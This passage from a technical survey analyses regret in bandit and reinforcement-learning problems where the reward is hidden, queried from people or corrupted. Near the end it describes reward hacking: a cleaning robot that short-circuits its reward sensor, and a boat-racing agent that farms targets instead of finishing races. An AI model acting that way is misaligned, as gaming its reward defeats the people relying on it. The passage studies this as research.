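The T^(2/3) rate is for the worst case, whereas Jeon and Van Roy average over a prior, which gives a much lower rate in the two-arm alignment problem. Suppose an agent pulls each arm n times, asks n questions about each, and then commits to the arm with the higher estimated mean. It is likely to choose wrongly only if the two means are within about 1/√n of each other. Under the uniform prior, the means are that close with probability about 1/√n, and a wrong choice then loses about 1/√n per step. The expected loss per step is therefore about 1/n, and total regret is about n + T/n, ignoring constants. Setting n = √T gives average regret of order √T.

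The same agent's worst-case regret grows faster than T^(2/3). If the means differ by about T^(−1/4), the agent often picks the wrong arm after √T questions and then incurs regret of about T^(3/4). A designer who trusts the prior should have the agent ask roughly √T questions, but protecting against unlucky parameters requires roughly T^(2/3) questions, which raises average regret to the same order.

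The classification also assumes that the environment may use any outcome probabilities, which makes the alignment problem hopeless as a partial monitoring game. We can describe each step by what an arm would show if pulled and what the person would answer if asked about it. The expected reward of a pull is the probability that the two match, but the agent never sees both at the same step. If each is 1 half the time, they might always match or never match, and the agent's signals would look the same either way.

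The agent can learn its reward only because Jeon and Van Roy fix φ and θ and draw observations and answers independently. For example, if two independent binary sequences are each 1 half the time, they match half the time. In general, the frequencies of ones determine how often the sequences match, so an agent that assumes independence can learn each frequency separately and calculate its reward without observing it.

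### Larger games

Real problems rarely have only a few possible outcomes, and the four classes may not cover every game when the number of outcomes is infinite. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, shows that for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, there is a game with infinitely many outcomes whose worst-case regret grows as T raised to that exponent, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

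Lattimore also gives a formula for the exponent. It uses the ratio of a single step's expected regret, raised to a power λ, to the information that the step provides. The exponent is 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the smallest power for which the agent can keep this ratio below a fixed bound, whatever it believes.

The formula agrees with the calculations above. In a bandit, the agent loses about Δ per step and gains about Δ² of information, so λ = 2 and the exponent is 1/2. Suppose instead that the agent learns only from queries, and makes one with probability Δ at each step. It then loses about Δ per step from asking and another Δ from possibly choosing the wrong option, but its expected information is only Δ · Δ² = Δ³, so λ = 3 and the exponent is 2/3.

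The familiar classes apply again if the losses and signals have enough structure. *Linear* partial monitoring allows infinitely many outcomes but requires each action's loss and signal to be linear functions of the hidden outcome. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves the same four-way classification for random signals. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) obtain the √T and T^(2/3) rates against an opponent who picks the outcomes in advance, using a method that is practical to compute for many such games.

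One of their examples is important for agents that learn from people's comparisons. At each step the agent picks two options and incurs the loss of both, but it observes only the difference between the two losses, so it never learns how good either option is. The game is still easy, because the difference is enough to find the better option and offering two nearly equal options loses very little. An agent therefore avoids the T^(2/3) rate if it can get comparisons during its ordinary work, but not if it must stop work to ask for them.

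In other problems the agent sees some information about the case before it acts, such as the text of an email. The regret rates are still √T and T^(2/3), but at every step the earlier general method that achieves them has to solve an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. In *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026) replace this method with simple exploration rules that have regret of the same order in T. They assume that the agent's class of models includes the true relation between what it sees and what happens.

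One application of the method is a service that answers questions with either a cheap, weak language model or an expensive, strong one. Using the strong model incurs a loss of 1, and a wrong answer from the weak model incurs a loss greater than 1. The service finds out whether the weak model was right only by consulting the strong one. The game is still easy, because the strong model is the best choice for difficult questions anyway, and using it near the boundary between difficult and manageable questions adds almost no loss. In the bandit alignment problem, a query to a person only provides information.

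### Learning from somebody who is learning

So far, the agent has learned from signals with a fixed relation to its reward. A person's choices can also reveal what they want, but the relation changes if the person is still learning what that is. Chan and colleagues model this as an *assistive bandit*. At each step, a human asks for an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or another. Only the human sees the reward, but both want the total to be high. Questions carry no penalty here, because the human makes a request at every step anyway.

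A robot that always pulls the most requested arm does well with a human who already knows which arm is best, but it can fail with a human who is still learning. Suppose that one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, which the human knows, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The human is *greedy*, asking at each step for the arm with the higher average so far, and starts with the unfamiliar one. The robot breaks ties in favour of the latest request. With probability 0.4, the first pull gives 0. The human then asks for the familiar arm at every later step, and the robot pulls it. From then on the team loses an average of 0.1 per step, so its expected long-run regret is at least 0.04 per step. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy human paired with this robot fails in this way with positive probability.

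The robot can prevent this by exploring on the human's behalf. It pulls each arm at scheduled steps that become increasingly rare, as Robbins's player did, and at all other times pulls the arm that the human has requested most. The human sees the payouts from the scheduled pulls, so the average payout from each arm converges to its true value, and the best arm eventually becomes the most requested. Chan and colleagues prove that the team's regret per step tends to zero whenever the human asks most often for the arm with the highest average so far, even if the human never explores.

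They also trained robots in a variant where the robot can either act itself or let the human act. A robot that expected the human to be learning first explored on the human's behalf, then watched what the human chose, and finally acted on what it had learned. A robot that assumed the human already knew the best arm skipped the exploration.

A human who is better at learning alone does not always make a better partner. Win-stay-lose-shift, the rule that Robbins tried first, has linear regret when a human uses it alone. But a robot that pulls arms for this human knows which arm it last pulled, so it can tell from the next request what reward that arm gave. It can reconstruct every reward this way and run any bandit algorithm, including an optimal one. A human who tracks each arm's average reward may do much better alone, but their requests reveal only which arm has the highest average so far.

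To decode the requests, the robot must know the human's rule. Suppose it knows only that the human either stays after a win and shifts after a loss, or does the reverse. Let the two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 if the human follows the first rule, and 0.1 and 0.8 if the human follows the second. Under either rule, the human asks for the same arm again 90% of the time after a pull of the first arm and 20% of the time after a pull of the second. The robot therefore can't distinguish the two cases, although the first arm is best in one and the second arm in the other. Every pull loses 0.7 on average in one of the cases, so the robot's regret over T pulls is at least 0.35T in at least one of them, as in Kosoy's example.

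## How particular agents score when asking costs reward

In the bandit alignment problem, the agent loses reward each time it asks a question, so it must decide how often to ask. A robot that learns from requests a human makes at every step doesn't face this decision. Jeon and Van Roy compare several agents on the beta-Bernoulli version, which has N arms and one query about each arm, so the number of actions |A| is 2N.

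The exact optimum is hard to compute. In the ordinary Bernoulli bandit with discounted reward, an agent can act optimally by calculating a number called the *Gittins index* separately for each arm and always pulling the arm with the highest index. This works because an arm's prospects change only when the agent pulls it. A query changes an arm's prospects without a pull. Jeon and Van Roy note that the conditions for the method fail here, and they study simpler rules instead.

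### Asking or exploring at a fixed rate

Lemma 1 in Jeon and Van Roy's paper shows that if an agent has a probability of at least δ of asking something in every block of τ steps, its regret over T steps is at least δT/τ. Each query adds at least 1 to the regret, because it earns −1 and the best arm's mean reward is never negative.

Developers of current AI systems gather human feedback in a separate phase before deployment, and could respond to gaps in that feedback by repeating the phase at regular intervals. Jeon and Van Roy call this highly suboptimal, but how suboptimal it is depends on the interval. In the two-arm problem, one query every 1,000 steps loses about 0.0016 per step. An agent that queries at this rate and otherwise learns to pull the better arm has a long-run average reward of 16/27 − 0.0016. It achieves more than 98% of the possible improvement over never asking, although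 its regret is still linear.

Lemma 2 covers agents that take every action with at least some fixed probability. The usual example is the *epsilon-greedy* agent, which acts at random in, say, 1% of steps and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Suppose it eventually identifies the better arm in the two-arm problem. A random choice among the two arms and two queries loses 91/108 on average, so with 1% random steps the agent loses about 0.0084 per step forever. Queries account for about 95% of this loss, and pulls of the worse arm account for the rest. If queries lost no reward, the total loss would be much smaller but would still grow linearly.

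### Exploring first and exploiting afterwards

An *explore-then-exploit* agent spends its first τ steps on whichever action it expects to give the most information about φ and θ, which is roughly the action it has tried least. After that, it takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward. It never asks again, because a query earns −1. It keeps learning about φ from its pulls, but its estimates of θ stop changing after step τ.

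By Theorem 3, the regret of such an agent is Ω(|A| + T). The |A| term comes from the even exploration, which tries poor actions as often as good ones. The T term arises because a finite number of answers always leaves some chance that the agent prefers the wrong arm and may keep pulling it forever.

Jeon and Van Roy stress that φ and θ are continuous, so identifying them exactly would take infinite information. The linear term does not depend on continuity. The agent in the hall with two locking doors has only one yes-or-no fact to learn, yet no finite number of unreliable answers makes it certain.

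The theorem does require τ to stay fixed as T grows. The earlier agent in the two-arm problem takes each of the four actions n times and then commits to an arm. Exploring adds about 3.4n to its regret. After that, for large n, the risk of having chosen the wrong arm adds about 5/(27n) per step.

- Over a million steps, the best choice is n ≈ 234, and regret is about 1,580.
- If the same agent runs for a billion steps, its regret is about 790,000.
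- An agent designed for a billion steps would use n ≈ 7,400 and have a regret of about 50,000.

An agent whose exploration time is tuned to its horizon T has an average regret of about 1.6√T. The doubling trick turns this family of agents, one for each horizon, into a single anytime agent with regret of the same order. An agent can therefore separate exploration from exploitation and still have sublinear regret, provided that the exploration phases recur and take up an ever smaller share of the time.

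Lemma 1 and Theorem 3 together show that a good agent can't stop asking and can't keep asking at a fixed rate, so it must ask forever but less and less often.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

*Thompson sampling*, which Thompson proposed in 1933, takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The agent draws one set of parameters from its posterior and acts as if they were true. It therefore tries several arms while it is unsure which is best, and settles on one as evidence accumulates. In the ordinary Bernoulli bandit, its regret is O(√(|A|T)).

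A query is never the best action, because it earns −1 and every arm has a mean reward of at least 0. An agent that uses Thompson sampling therefore never queries, however little it knows about the person.

Lemma 4 also includes the claim that the agent picks uniformly at random among the arms at every step. This is true before the agent has learned anything, and with two arms it remains true afterwards, but with three or more arms it appears to be false. An arm's mean reward is 1/2 + xy/2, where x = 2φ − 1, y = 2θ − 1, and y is uniform on [−1, 1] for an agent that never asks. Suppose the agent has learned from its pulls that arm 1 always gives 1 (x = 1), while arms 2 and 3 give 1 very nearly half the time (x ≈ 0). Arm 1 is then the best if y₁ is positive and the worst if y₁ is negative, so Thompson sampling pulls it half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

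The problem does not arise with two arms. Each xy is as likely to take any value as its opposite, so the difference between the two arms is symmetric about zero, whatever the x's are.

The mistake does not affect Theorem 5, which states that Thompson sampling has linear regret. Without questions, every arm has an expected reward of 1/2, so the agent's choice of arm makes no difference. The agent loses 5/54 per step with two arms. With 16 arms, the informed optimum earns about 0.80 per step, so the agent loses about 0.30.

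*Upper confidence bound* algorithms, which pull the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, fail for a similar reason. The highest reward a query could plausibly earn is −1, so even an optimistic estimate gives the algorithm no reason to choose it.

The failure of some agents to take informative actions that earn less reward was already known from problems with visible rewards. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) describes a problem with K ordinary actions, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Another action gives a reward of 1/(2k), where k is the number of the good action. This reward is never the highest available, but it reveals k at once. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds never take the revealing action and instead try the ordinary ones in turn. If K is 100, they lose about 50 in reward on average before they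 find the good action, while an agent that takes the revealing action first loses less than 1.

In that problem, Thompson sampling is slow but eventually succeeds, because trying an ordinary action shows whether it is the good one. In the alignment problem, no arm reveals anything about θ, so the agent never makes progress.

### Information-directed sampling

An agent needs some reason to take an action that it knows is not the best. Russo and Van Roy supply one with *information-directed sampling*. At each step the agent considers every possible way of randomising among its actions, and for each one it calculates the *information ratio*,

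(expected loss)² / (expected information gain).

It then chooses its action at random, using the probabilities that minimize this ratio. The loss is measured relative to the informed optimum. The information gain is a *mutual information*, the amount by which the agent expects the next observation to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. A query that loses reward can still have a low ratio if the agent learns enough from it.

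To see how often this agent asks, suppose it already knows what its arms show, so that a pull teaches it nothing more. Let Δ be the expected loss from pulling the arm that looks best, c the loss from a query, and g the information that a query provides. If the agent asks with probability q and otherwise pulls, the ratio is

[Δ + q(c − Δ)]² / (qg).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = Δ/(c − Δ), as long as this is no more than 1. The result does not depend on the information g. With c = 1.6, roughly its average in the two-arm problem, an agent asks about once in 15 steps when it expects to lose 0.1 per pull, about once in 159 steps when it expects to lose 0.01, and about once in 1,600 when it expects to lose 0.001. At every stage, asking adds Δ to the expected loss, as much as the agent expects to lose by pulling the wrong arm.

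Information-directed sampling therefore never stops asking, but it asks less and less often, without following a schedule or knowing the horizon. Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to randomise among more than two actions at a time. In the example above, it chooses randomly between a pull and a query, with weighted probabilities.

Randomising is essential to this. Russo and Van Roy consider an agent that chooses between a fair coin and another coin, which lands heads with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose the agent's posterior determines its choice. If it ever chooses the fair coin, it learns nothing, so its posterior stays the same and it chooses the fair coin forever. If it always tosses the other coin, it does so even when that coin lands heads with probability only 1/4. Either way, regret is linear for some prior. An agent that tosses the other coin with a small probability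 avoids both outcomes.

Russo and Van Roy count only information about which action is best, while Jeon and Van Roy count all information about φ and θ. The difference can matter in an example from Russo and Van Roy, where a shop may show a customer any selection of products and the customer always picks their favourite from those shown. The best selection is every product. But an agent that adds a bonus for information about the customer's full ranking may withhold the favourite to find out what comes second, even though the ranking doesn't affect what it should show.

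In the alignment problem, all queries have the same expected loss, so an agent that follows Jeon and Van Roy's definition always prefers the query that provides the most information about θ. This is roughly the query it has asked least, even if its arm has no realistic chance of being the best. With 16 arms, most of the questions are about arms that the agent could ignore. Counting only information about the best action would direct the questions to arms that could still be the best, though that quantity is harder to calculate.

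### What the proof guarantees

The information ratio also leads to a bound on regret. By definition, the expected loss at each step is the square root of the ratio times the information gained. Adding up the steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Theorem 6, which holds for every agent:

Regret(π, T) ≤ √(sum of the expected information ratios) · √(total information gained).

An agent's regret can be large only if its ratios are high or it has a lot to learn. For ordinary bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy show that information-directed sampling keeps the ratio at or below |A|/2 at every step. The ratios therefore sum to at most |A|T/2 over T steps. Since the total information about the best action can't exceed ln |A|, regret is at most of order √T, multiplied by a factor that depends on |A|.

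In the alignment problem there is no such limit on the total information, because φ and θ are continuous. But Jeon and Van Roy prove that the agent gains at most |A| ln(4T) in T steps, which grows very slowly. The ratios are the harder part. To bound them, the paper uses a modified Thompson sampling agent, which draws an arm in the usual way but then asks about it with probability ε instead of pulling it. At any given history, information-directed sampling has the smallest possible ratio, so its ratio is no larger than the modified agent's. For ε up to 1/2, this bounds the sum of the expected ratios by

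|A|T/ε + 32ε²T².

The first term is large if the modified agent rarely asks, since it then learns little, and the second is large if it often asks. Jeon and Van Roy set ε to √(|A|/T) when T is large, and arrive at Theorem 9:

Regret ≤ √(33 ln 4T) · |A|^(3/4) · T^(3/4).

The bound is sublinear, which is enough for the best possible long-run average reward, but it is a weak guide to regret over finite horizons. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no agent's regret can exceed 2T after T steps. With 16 arms, |A| is 32, and the bound falls below 2T only after about 1.1 billion steps. It falls below 0.30T, the regret of an agent that never asks, only after nearly 4 trillion steps.

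Part of this weakness is avoidable. In deriving Theorem 9, Jeon and Van Roy replace ε² by the larger number ε. If we keep ε² and set ε to (1/4)(|A|/T)^(1/3), the sum of the ratios is at most 6|A|^(2/3)T^(4/3), and the same theorem gives

Regret ≤ √(6 ln 4T) · |A|^(5/6) · T^(2/3).

With 16 arms, this bound falls below 2T after about 600,000 steps and below 0.30T after about 290 million. The rate in T is also better, but the dependence on the number of actions is slightly worse.

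### The experiment

Jeon and Van Roy compared the regret of information-directed sampling with that of two explore-then-exploit agents, averaged over ten 16-armed problems drawn at random from the prior. One explore-then-exploit agent explored for 3,200 steps, which allowed about 100 tries of each action, and the other explored for 16,000 steps, which allowed about 500.

Half of the exploratory steps taken by both explore-then-exploit agents were queries, which lose about 1.80 each, and the other half were pulls of arms chosen without regard to reward, which lose about 0.30 each. The total loss works out at about 3,400 for the shorter exploration and 16,900 for the longer. After exploration, the agents' regret grew more slowly at first but then became linear again, because in some problems they had not identified the best arm. Information-directed sampling had lower regret, which grew approximately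 as √t at long horizons. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that its true rate is √(|A|T), as in an ordinary bandit.

The comparison supports Theorem 3, but it omits an agent whose exploration time increases with the horizon, which would also have an average regret of order √T. A rough calculation suggests that the two fixed agents lose about 0.006 and 0.001 per step after exploring. At these rates, the longer exploration is worthwhile only if the agent runs for nearly three million steps or more.

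Ten problems are also a small sample for estimating a growth rate. In about 9% of problems with 16 arms, the best two arms have means within 0.01 of each other. A sample of ten contains about one such problem on average, and the measured regret at long horizons may depend heavily on whether the sample contains none or two.

### Why the average can grow as √T or more slowly

The √t growth in the experiment is compatible with the worst-case rate of T^(2/3), because near-ties between arms are rare under a smooth prior, and pulling the worse arm in a near-tie loses little reward. In the two-arm problem, the means are within 0.01 of each other in about 4% of cases, and the loss in those cases is at most 0.01 per step. This is why the earlier estimate gave an average regret of order √T for an agent that asks about √T questions.

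That estimate assumes the agent asks the same number of questions in every problem. An agent that adapts to the answers should do better, because it can almost stop asking once one arm is clearly ahead. A gap of size g takes about 1/g² questions to resolve. Problems with gaps between g and 2g make up a share proportional to g, so they add about 1/g to average regret. Gaps below T^(−1/3) are not worth resolving within T steps, so average regret is about T^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

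Information-directed sampling adjusts to the answers. In a near-tie, its expected loss Δ falls as 1/√n, and the formula for q implies that the number of questions grows as t^(2/3). If one arm is clearly better, Δ falls exponentially with n, and the number of questions grows only as ln t. The √t in the experiment may therefore reflect a mixture of easy and difficult problems at the horizons tested, and the average could grow more slowly at longer ones. This argument is heuristic, and Jeon and Van Roy leave the lower bound open.

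| Rate | What it describes | Basis | Rate at T = 1,000,000, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | Average regret of information-directed sampling | Theorem 9 | 31,600 |
| T^(2/3) | The same | Theorem 9's proof with a better ε | 10,000 |
| T^(2/3) | Worst-case regret of the best agent | Balance of queries against mistakes | 10,000 |
| √T | Average regret of information-directed sampling | Experiment | 1,000 |
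| T^(1/3) | Average regret of an agent that adapts its questions | Rough estimate | 100 |

### How close to optimal?

Information-directed sampling looks only one step ahead, valuing information by a fixed formula rather than by working out what the agent could later do with it. Researchers have since examined how much this shortcut hurts performance, mostly in problems where the agent sees its reward.

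Russo and Van Roy tested information-directed sampling on ordinary Bernoulli bandits with ten arms and 1,000 steps. Its average regret was 18.0, against 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 130.7 for a standard upper confidence bound algorithm. The test is fairly demanding because the other methods work well in such bandits. But each decision took about 0.011 seconds, more than 400 times as long as with Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy left open whether the method attains the logarithmic lower bound of Lai and Robbins.

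Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, answer a version of this question for linear bandits, where each action has a known list of d features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Taking one action can therefore reveal a lot about another, and the most efficient way to find the best action may be to take one the agent knows is worse. Earlier work had shown that Thompson sampling and optimistic algorithms do not achieve the lowest possible long-run regret in linear bandits, for much the same reason that they never ask in the alignment problem.

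The algorithm of Kirschner and colleagues takes the action that looks best whenever the evidence against every alternative is strong enough. Otherwise, it minimises an information ratio that uses their own measure of information. The required evidence grows with time, so the algorithm keeps returning to exploration, but the number of exploratory steps grows only as a power of ln T. They prove that for fixed weights with a single best action, regret divided by ln T tends to the smallest value that any consistently good agent can achieve. The algorithm's worst-case regret is at most of order d√T ln T.

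The logarithmic guarantee may take a very long time to become informative, because the other terms in the bound can depend exponentially on 1/gap, where the gap is the difference between the best two actions. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes a noisy reward after every action, so it does not apply directly to a hidden objective.

In very small problems, an agent can be compared directly with the optimum. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies two coins and only two possible states of the world, with discounted reward. In the symmetric case, one coin lands heads with probability θ and the other with probability 1 − θ, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Tossing either coin gives the agent the same amount of information, so information-directed sampling always tosses the coin that looks better, which is also the optimal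 policy. Regret stays bounded as the discount factor γ approaches 1, reaching about 5 for θ = 0.55 and 1.25 for θ = 0.7 if the agent starts with no preference.

In Hirling and colleagues' other case, one coin is known to be fair, so tossing it gives no information, and the second is biased in an unknown direction. The optimal agent sometimes tosses the second coin even when it believes the fair coin is better. Information-directed sampling does this too rarely. Hirling and colleagues therefore try a version that gives more weight to information by replacing the squared loss in the ratio with the loss itself, and they adapt the measure of information to discounting. This version is still not optimal, but its regret grows logarithmically with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), as the optimal agent's does. For other pairs of coins, it sometimes explores too much, and the best weight varies with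 the coins and the discount factor.

The fair coin resembles an arm in the alignment problem, because the agent can earn reward from it without learning what it needs to know. But the second coin is a more attractive source of information than a query, since it may turn out to be the better coin. The two possible worlds also differ by a fixed amount, which rules out near-ties. The uniform prior of the alignment problem allows them, and the agent must then keep giving up reward for answers that may turn out to make almost no difference.

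## Measuring performance when nobody records the reward

Hirling and colleagues could compare their agents with the optimum because they had specified both possible worlds. Jeon and Van Roy drew φ and θ themselves, so they could calculate the regret of agents that never saw a reward. When an agent works for a real person, nobody has drawn θ, so anyone evaluating the agent has less information.

### Three evaluators

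An experimenter who has set φ and θ knows the mean reward of every action, so can compute regret at any horizon from the agent's actions alone.

The agent can only estimate its regret. At each step, it can use its posterior to subtract the expected reward of its next action from the expected value of the benchmark R*. In the two-arm problem, this difference is 5/54 before the agent has observed anything, and it tends to shrink as the agent learns. If the agent's prior and its model of the person are right, the sum of these differences over T steps has the same expectation as the agent's regret.

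An agent with a wrong model can be sure that it is doing well when it is doing badly. Suppose the person takes 1 to mean "no", and so answers 1 with probability 1 − θᵢ when asked about arm i. The agent's estimate of θᵢ converges to 1 − θᵢ, and its estimate of the arm's mean reward converges to 1 − μᵢ. It settles on the worse arm and earns 11/27, or about 0.41, per step, but it calculates that it earns 16/27 and that its regret per step is close to zero. Its actual regret is 5/27 per step, twice that of an agent that never asks. More questions will not expose the mistake, because a person with the opposite preferences who understood the question would give the same answers.

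An outside evaluator usually has only people's reports. Suppose each pull pleases the person with probability equal to its mean reward μ, and the person reports this correctly 80% of the time. The share of favourable reports is then

0.8μ + 0.2(1 − μ) = 0.2 + 0.6μ.

An agent that earns 16/27 per step gets favourable reports 55.6% of the time, and one that earns 1/2 gets them 50% of the time. A thousand reports have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the two agents apart. To recover the average reward μ, however, the evaluator has to know how reliable the reports are. An evaluator who took them at face value would estimate the better agent's average reward at 0.556 instead of 0.593.

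Regret is harder to estimate than average reward. Reports on what the agent did are enough to estimate its average reward over the period observed, but estimating regret also requires the best arm's average reward, and the agent may have stopped pulling that arm long ago. The evaluator would have to pull the other arms or ask the person to imagine the results. Neither estimate determines the long-run average, because a finite record is compatible with any lower limit of the average reward.

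Sometimes only an outside evaluator can see the result of an agent's action. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person from assassins only by blocking the bullets with its own body. We can model the robot's destruction by having it receive the same special observation forever afterwards. If its reward depends only on what it observes, the reward after its destruction must then be the same whether or not the person escaped.

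### Replacing the reward by its expected value

After each step, an agent with a hidden objective can calculate the expected value of the hidden reward, given everything it has observed, and use that as its reward. Kosoy points out that this substitution doesn't change any policy's expected total reward, because the average of the conditional expectations is the overall expectation. The long-run average reward, as Jeon and Van Roy define it, therefore stays the same too.

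Regret does change, because the substitution also applies to the benchmark. The benchmark agent still knows how the environment behaves and how the person will answer, but the rule that scores it starts from the prior and gives no credit for a good choice until the history contains evidence that it is good. In Kosoy's words, the reference agent "pretends not to know the true environment" when it computes the reward.

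In the two-arm problem with a horizon of nine steps, an agent that never asks has an expected regret of 9 · 5/54, or about 0.83, against the original benchmark. Under the substituted reward, every pull by an agent that has not asked scores exactly 1/2, even if the agent is the informed one. The informed agent could ask a question whose answer it can predict, to put evidence on record. The answer would raise the score of each later pull to at most 2/3, a gain of at most 8/6 over the remaining eight steps, but the query loses 3/2. Further questions do no better. The informed agent therefore never asks and scores 9/2 in total, the same as the agent that never asks, which therefore has no regret under this reward.

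Over a million steps, it would be worthwhile for the informed agent to put several hundred answers on record, and its score per step would come close to the original benchmark. Changing the benchmark therefore makes little difference to regret per step in this case. In Kosoy's unlearnable example, however, it removes the regret entirely, because no evidence is ever available.

The ranking of agents does not change in either case, because the substitution shifts every agent's regret by the same amount. The substitution matters when someone takes sublinear regret as a sign that the agent has learned its objective, because an agent with no substituted regret may have faced a problem in which no agent could learn anything.

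Kosoy also warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need far more computation if it ignores where the substituted reward came from. This reward is more complicated than the original because it depends on the agent's beliefs, and hence on its whole history.

### Benchmarks that the signals can support

The substitution uses a prior to lower the benchmark. In *On-line Learning with Imperfect Monitoring*, Mannor and Shimkin lower it without a prior by comparing the agent's reward with the best reward it could guarantee against every environment that would have produced the same signals. Rustichini had shown in 1999 that there is a strategy that always reaches a benchmark of this kind in the long run, but gave no algorithm.

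In one example, a computer sends packets over one of three links, only one of which works at a time. The computer cannot detect whether a packet arrives. A router that can identify which link was working sends back a single bit, which is *a* for link 1, *b* for link 3, and either one with equal probability for link 2.

Suppose the computer receives *a* and *b* equally often. Link 2 might always work, in which case choosing it every time would deliver every packet. Or links 1 and 3 might each work half the time, in which case the best choice would deliver half. Both cases, and any mixture of them, produce the same signals. In the worst mixture each link works a third of the time, so the computer can guarantee delivery of only 1/3 of the packets, by choosing links at random. The weakened benchmark is therefore 1/3, whichever case is true.

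The benchmark rises when the signals are more informative. If the computer receives *a* only 10% of the time, then link 2 works at most 20% of the time, because half of link 2's signals would be *a*. Link 3 therefore works at least 80% of the time, so the benchmark is 0.8.

Mannor and Shimkin give an algorithm that reaches this benchmark when the agent's actions do not affect the signals. The agent works in stages of 1, 4, 9, 16, … steps and chooses its actions with fixed probabilities within each stage. At the end of a stage, it credits itself with the lowest average reward that the signals allow. If its accumulated credit is below the benchmark, it chooses probabilities for the next stage that will move the credit closer to the benchmark whatever the environment does. With probability 1, the lower limit of its average reward minus the benchmark is at least zero. The agent needs no record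 of its rewards, but it must know the reward of every action in every case and how the signals arise.

When the agent's actions do affect the signals, the target may have to be lower still. In Mannor and Shimkin's other example, a doctor treats patients who have either disease A or disease B. Treatment 1 works only against A and treatment 2 only against B, and the doctor sees results only for treatment 2. Suppose the doctor has given treatment 1 to half the patients, and treatment 2 has worked for 90% of the others. If the mix of diseases were known to be constant, the best single treatment would succeed 90% of the time. But the mix may have been different among the patients whose results the doctor didn't see. The target that Mannor and Shimkin can guarantee here is 70%, because it counts each unseen result as half a success.

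An agent that meets a weakened benchmark has made good use of its signals but may still perform very poorly. If link 2 was working all along, the computer that chose links at random lost two packets out of three, yet its regret against the weakened benchmark is zero.

### Assuming the worst about rewards nobody sees

In a monitored Markov decision process, the monitor may permanently hide some rewards from the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses the *minimax-optimal* policy as its benchmark. This is the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value. If the agent can eventually observe every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is the same as the optimal policy.

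A minimax-optimal policy, which has the best worst-case reward, need not have the lowest worst-case regret. Suppose one action earns 0.1 and another earns either −1 or 1, but the agent never observes which. The minimax-optimal policy always takes the first action, so its regret is 0.9 per step if the second action earns 1. A policy that takes the second action 45% of the time has regret of about 0.5 per step whether that action earns −1 or 1. A designer will prefer this second policy if they care more about limiting missed opportunities than about avoiding disasters.

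Pessimism also discourages exploration, while the usual remedy, optimism, can fail when rewards are hidden. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin close by on the agent's left and a large coin far to its right. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are very valuable, so it goes to the nearer one without pushing the button. It sees nothing that would correct its estimate, so it does the same forever. The optimal policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push the button to learn this.

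The 2025 algorithm therefore separates two tasks. In some episodes the agent tries to see rewards it has never seen, and in the others it acts on what it knows and treats rewards it has never seen as the worst possible. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of its policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but a limited number of steps. Apart from constants and logarithms, that number is at most

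S·A·H / [ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ],

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions (counting those of the monitor), H is the longest possible episode, and ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. The value here is a discounted sum, calculated with the pessimistic rewards.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the factor that multiplies S·A·H is 2 × 10¹¹, so the bound helps little in planning a real run. It also doesn't imply sublinear regret, since the policy may fall short by ε forever. But its dependence on ρ is informative, since halving the chance of seeing a reward doubles the bound, and the paper proves that this dependence is essentially unavoidable for bandits.

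The experiments tested the algorithm on a small grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose rewards the agent could never see. The agent could press a button to turn on the monitor, but lost 0.2 reward for each step it stayed on. In the harder version, the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time when on. The agent still learned to turn the monitor off, avoid the cells with hidden rewards and go to the chest. An earlier algorithm by Parisi and colleagues kept visiting those cells because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about them. Across 48 test problems, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

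However, the invisible cells in the grid had a reward of −10, so pessimism happened to be right. If one of them had held a second, larger treasure, the same agent would have avoided it and still counted as minimax-optimal. According to a footnote, the earlier algorithm also converges to the minimax-optimal policy if its initial guesses are pessimistic. Part of the difference on this grid therefore comes from how the two algorithms treat cells that neither can learn about.

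### Reports that may be false

In the settings so far, the signal has been missing or noisy, but the agent has known how it arises. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that sees a reward at every step but can't be sure it is the true one. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* turns it into the reward the agent sees. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. In another, which actually happened, an agent in a boat-racing game lost every race but scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

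Their first theorem assumes that any true rewards and any corruption function are possible. Under this assumption, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy.

The proof pairs each world with its mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption function in the mirror world reverses this change, so the agent sees the same rewards as before. It therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its two true totals over t steps add up to t. Suppose the best possible total in the first world is M and the worst is m. The best total in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's two regrets add up to

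M + (t − m) − t = M − m,

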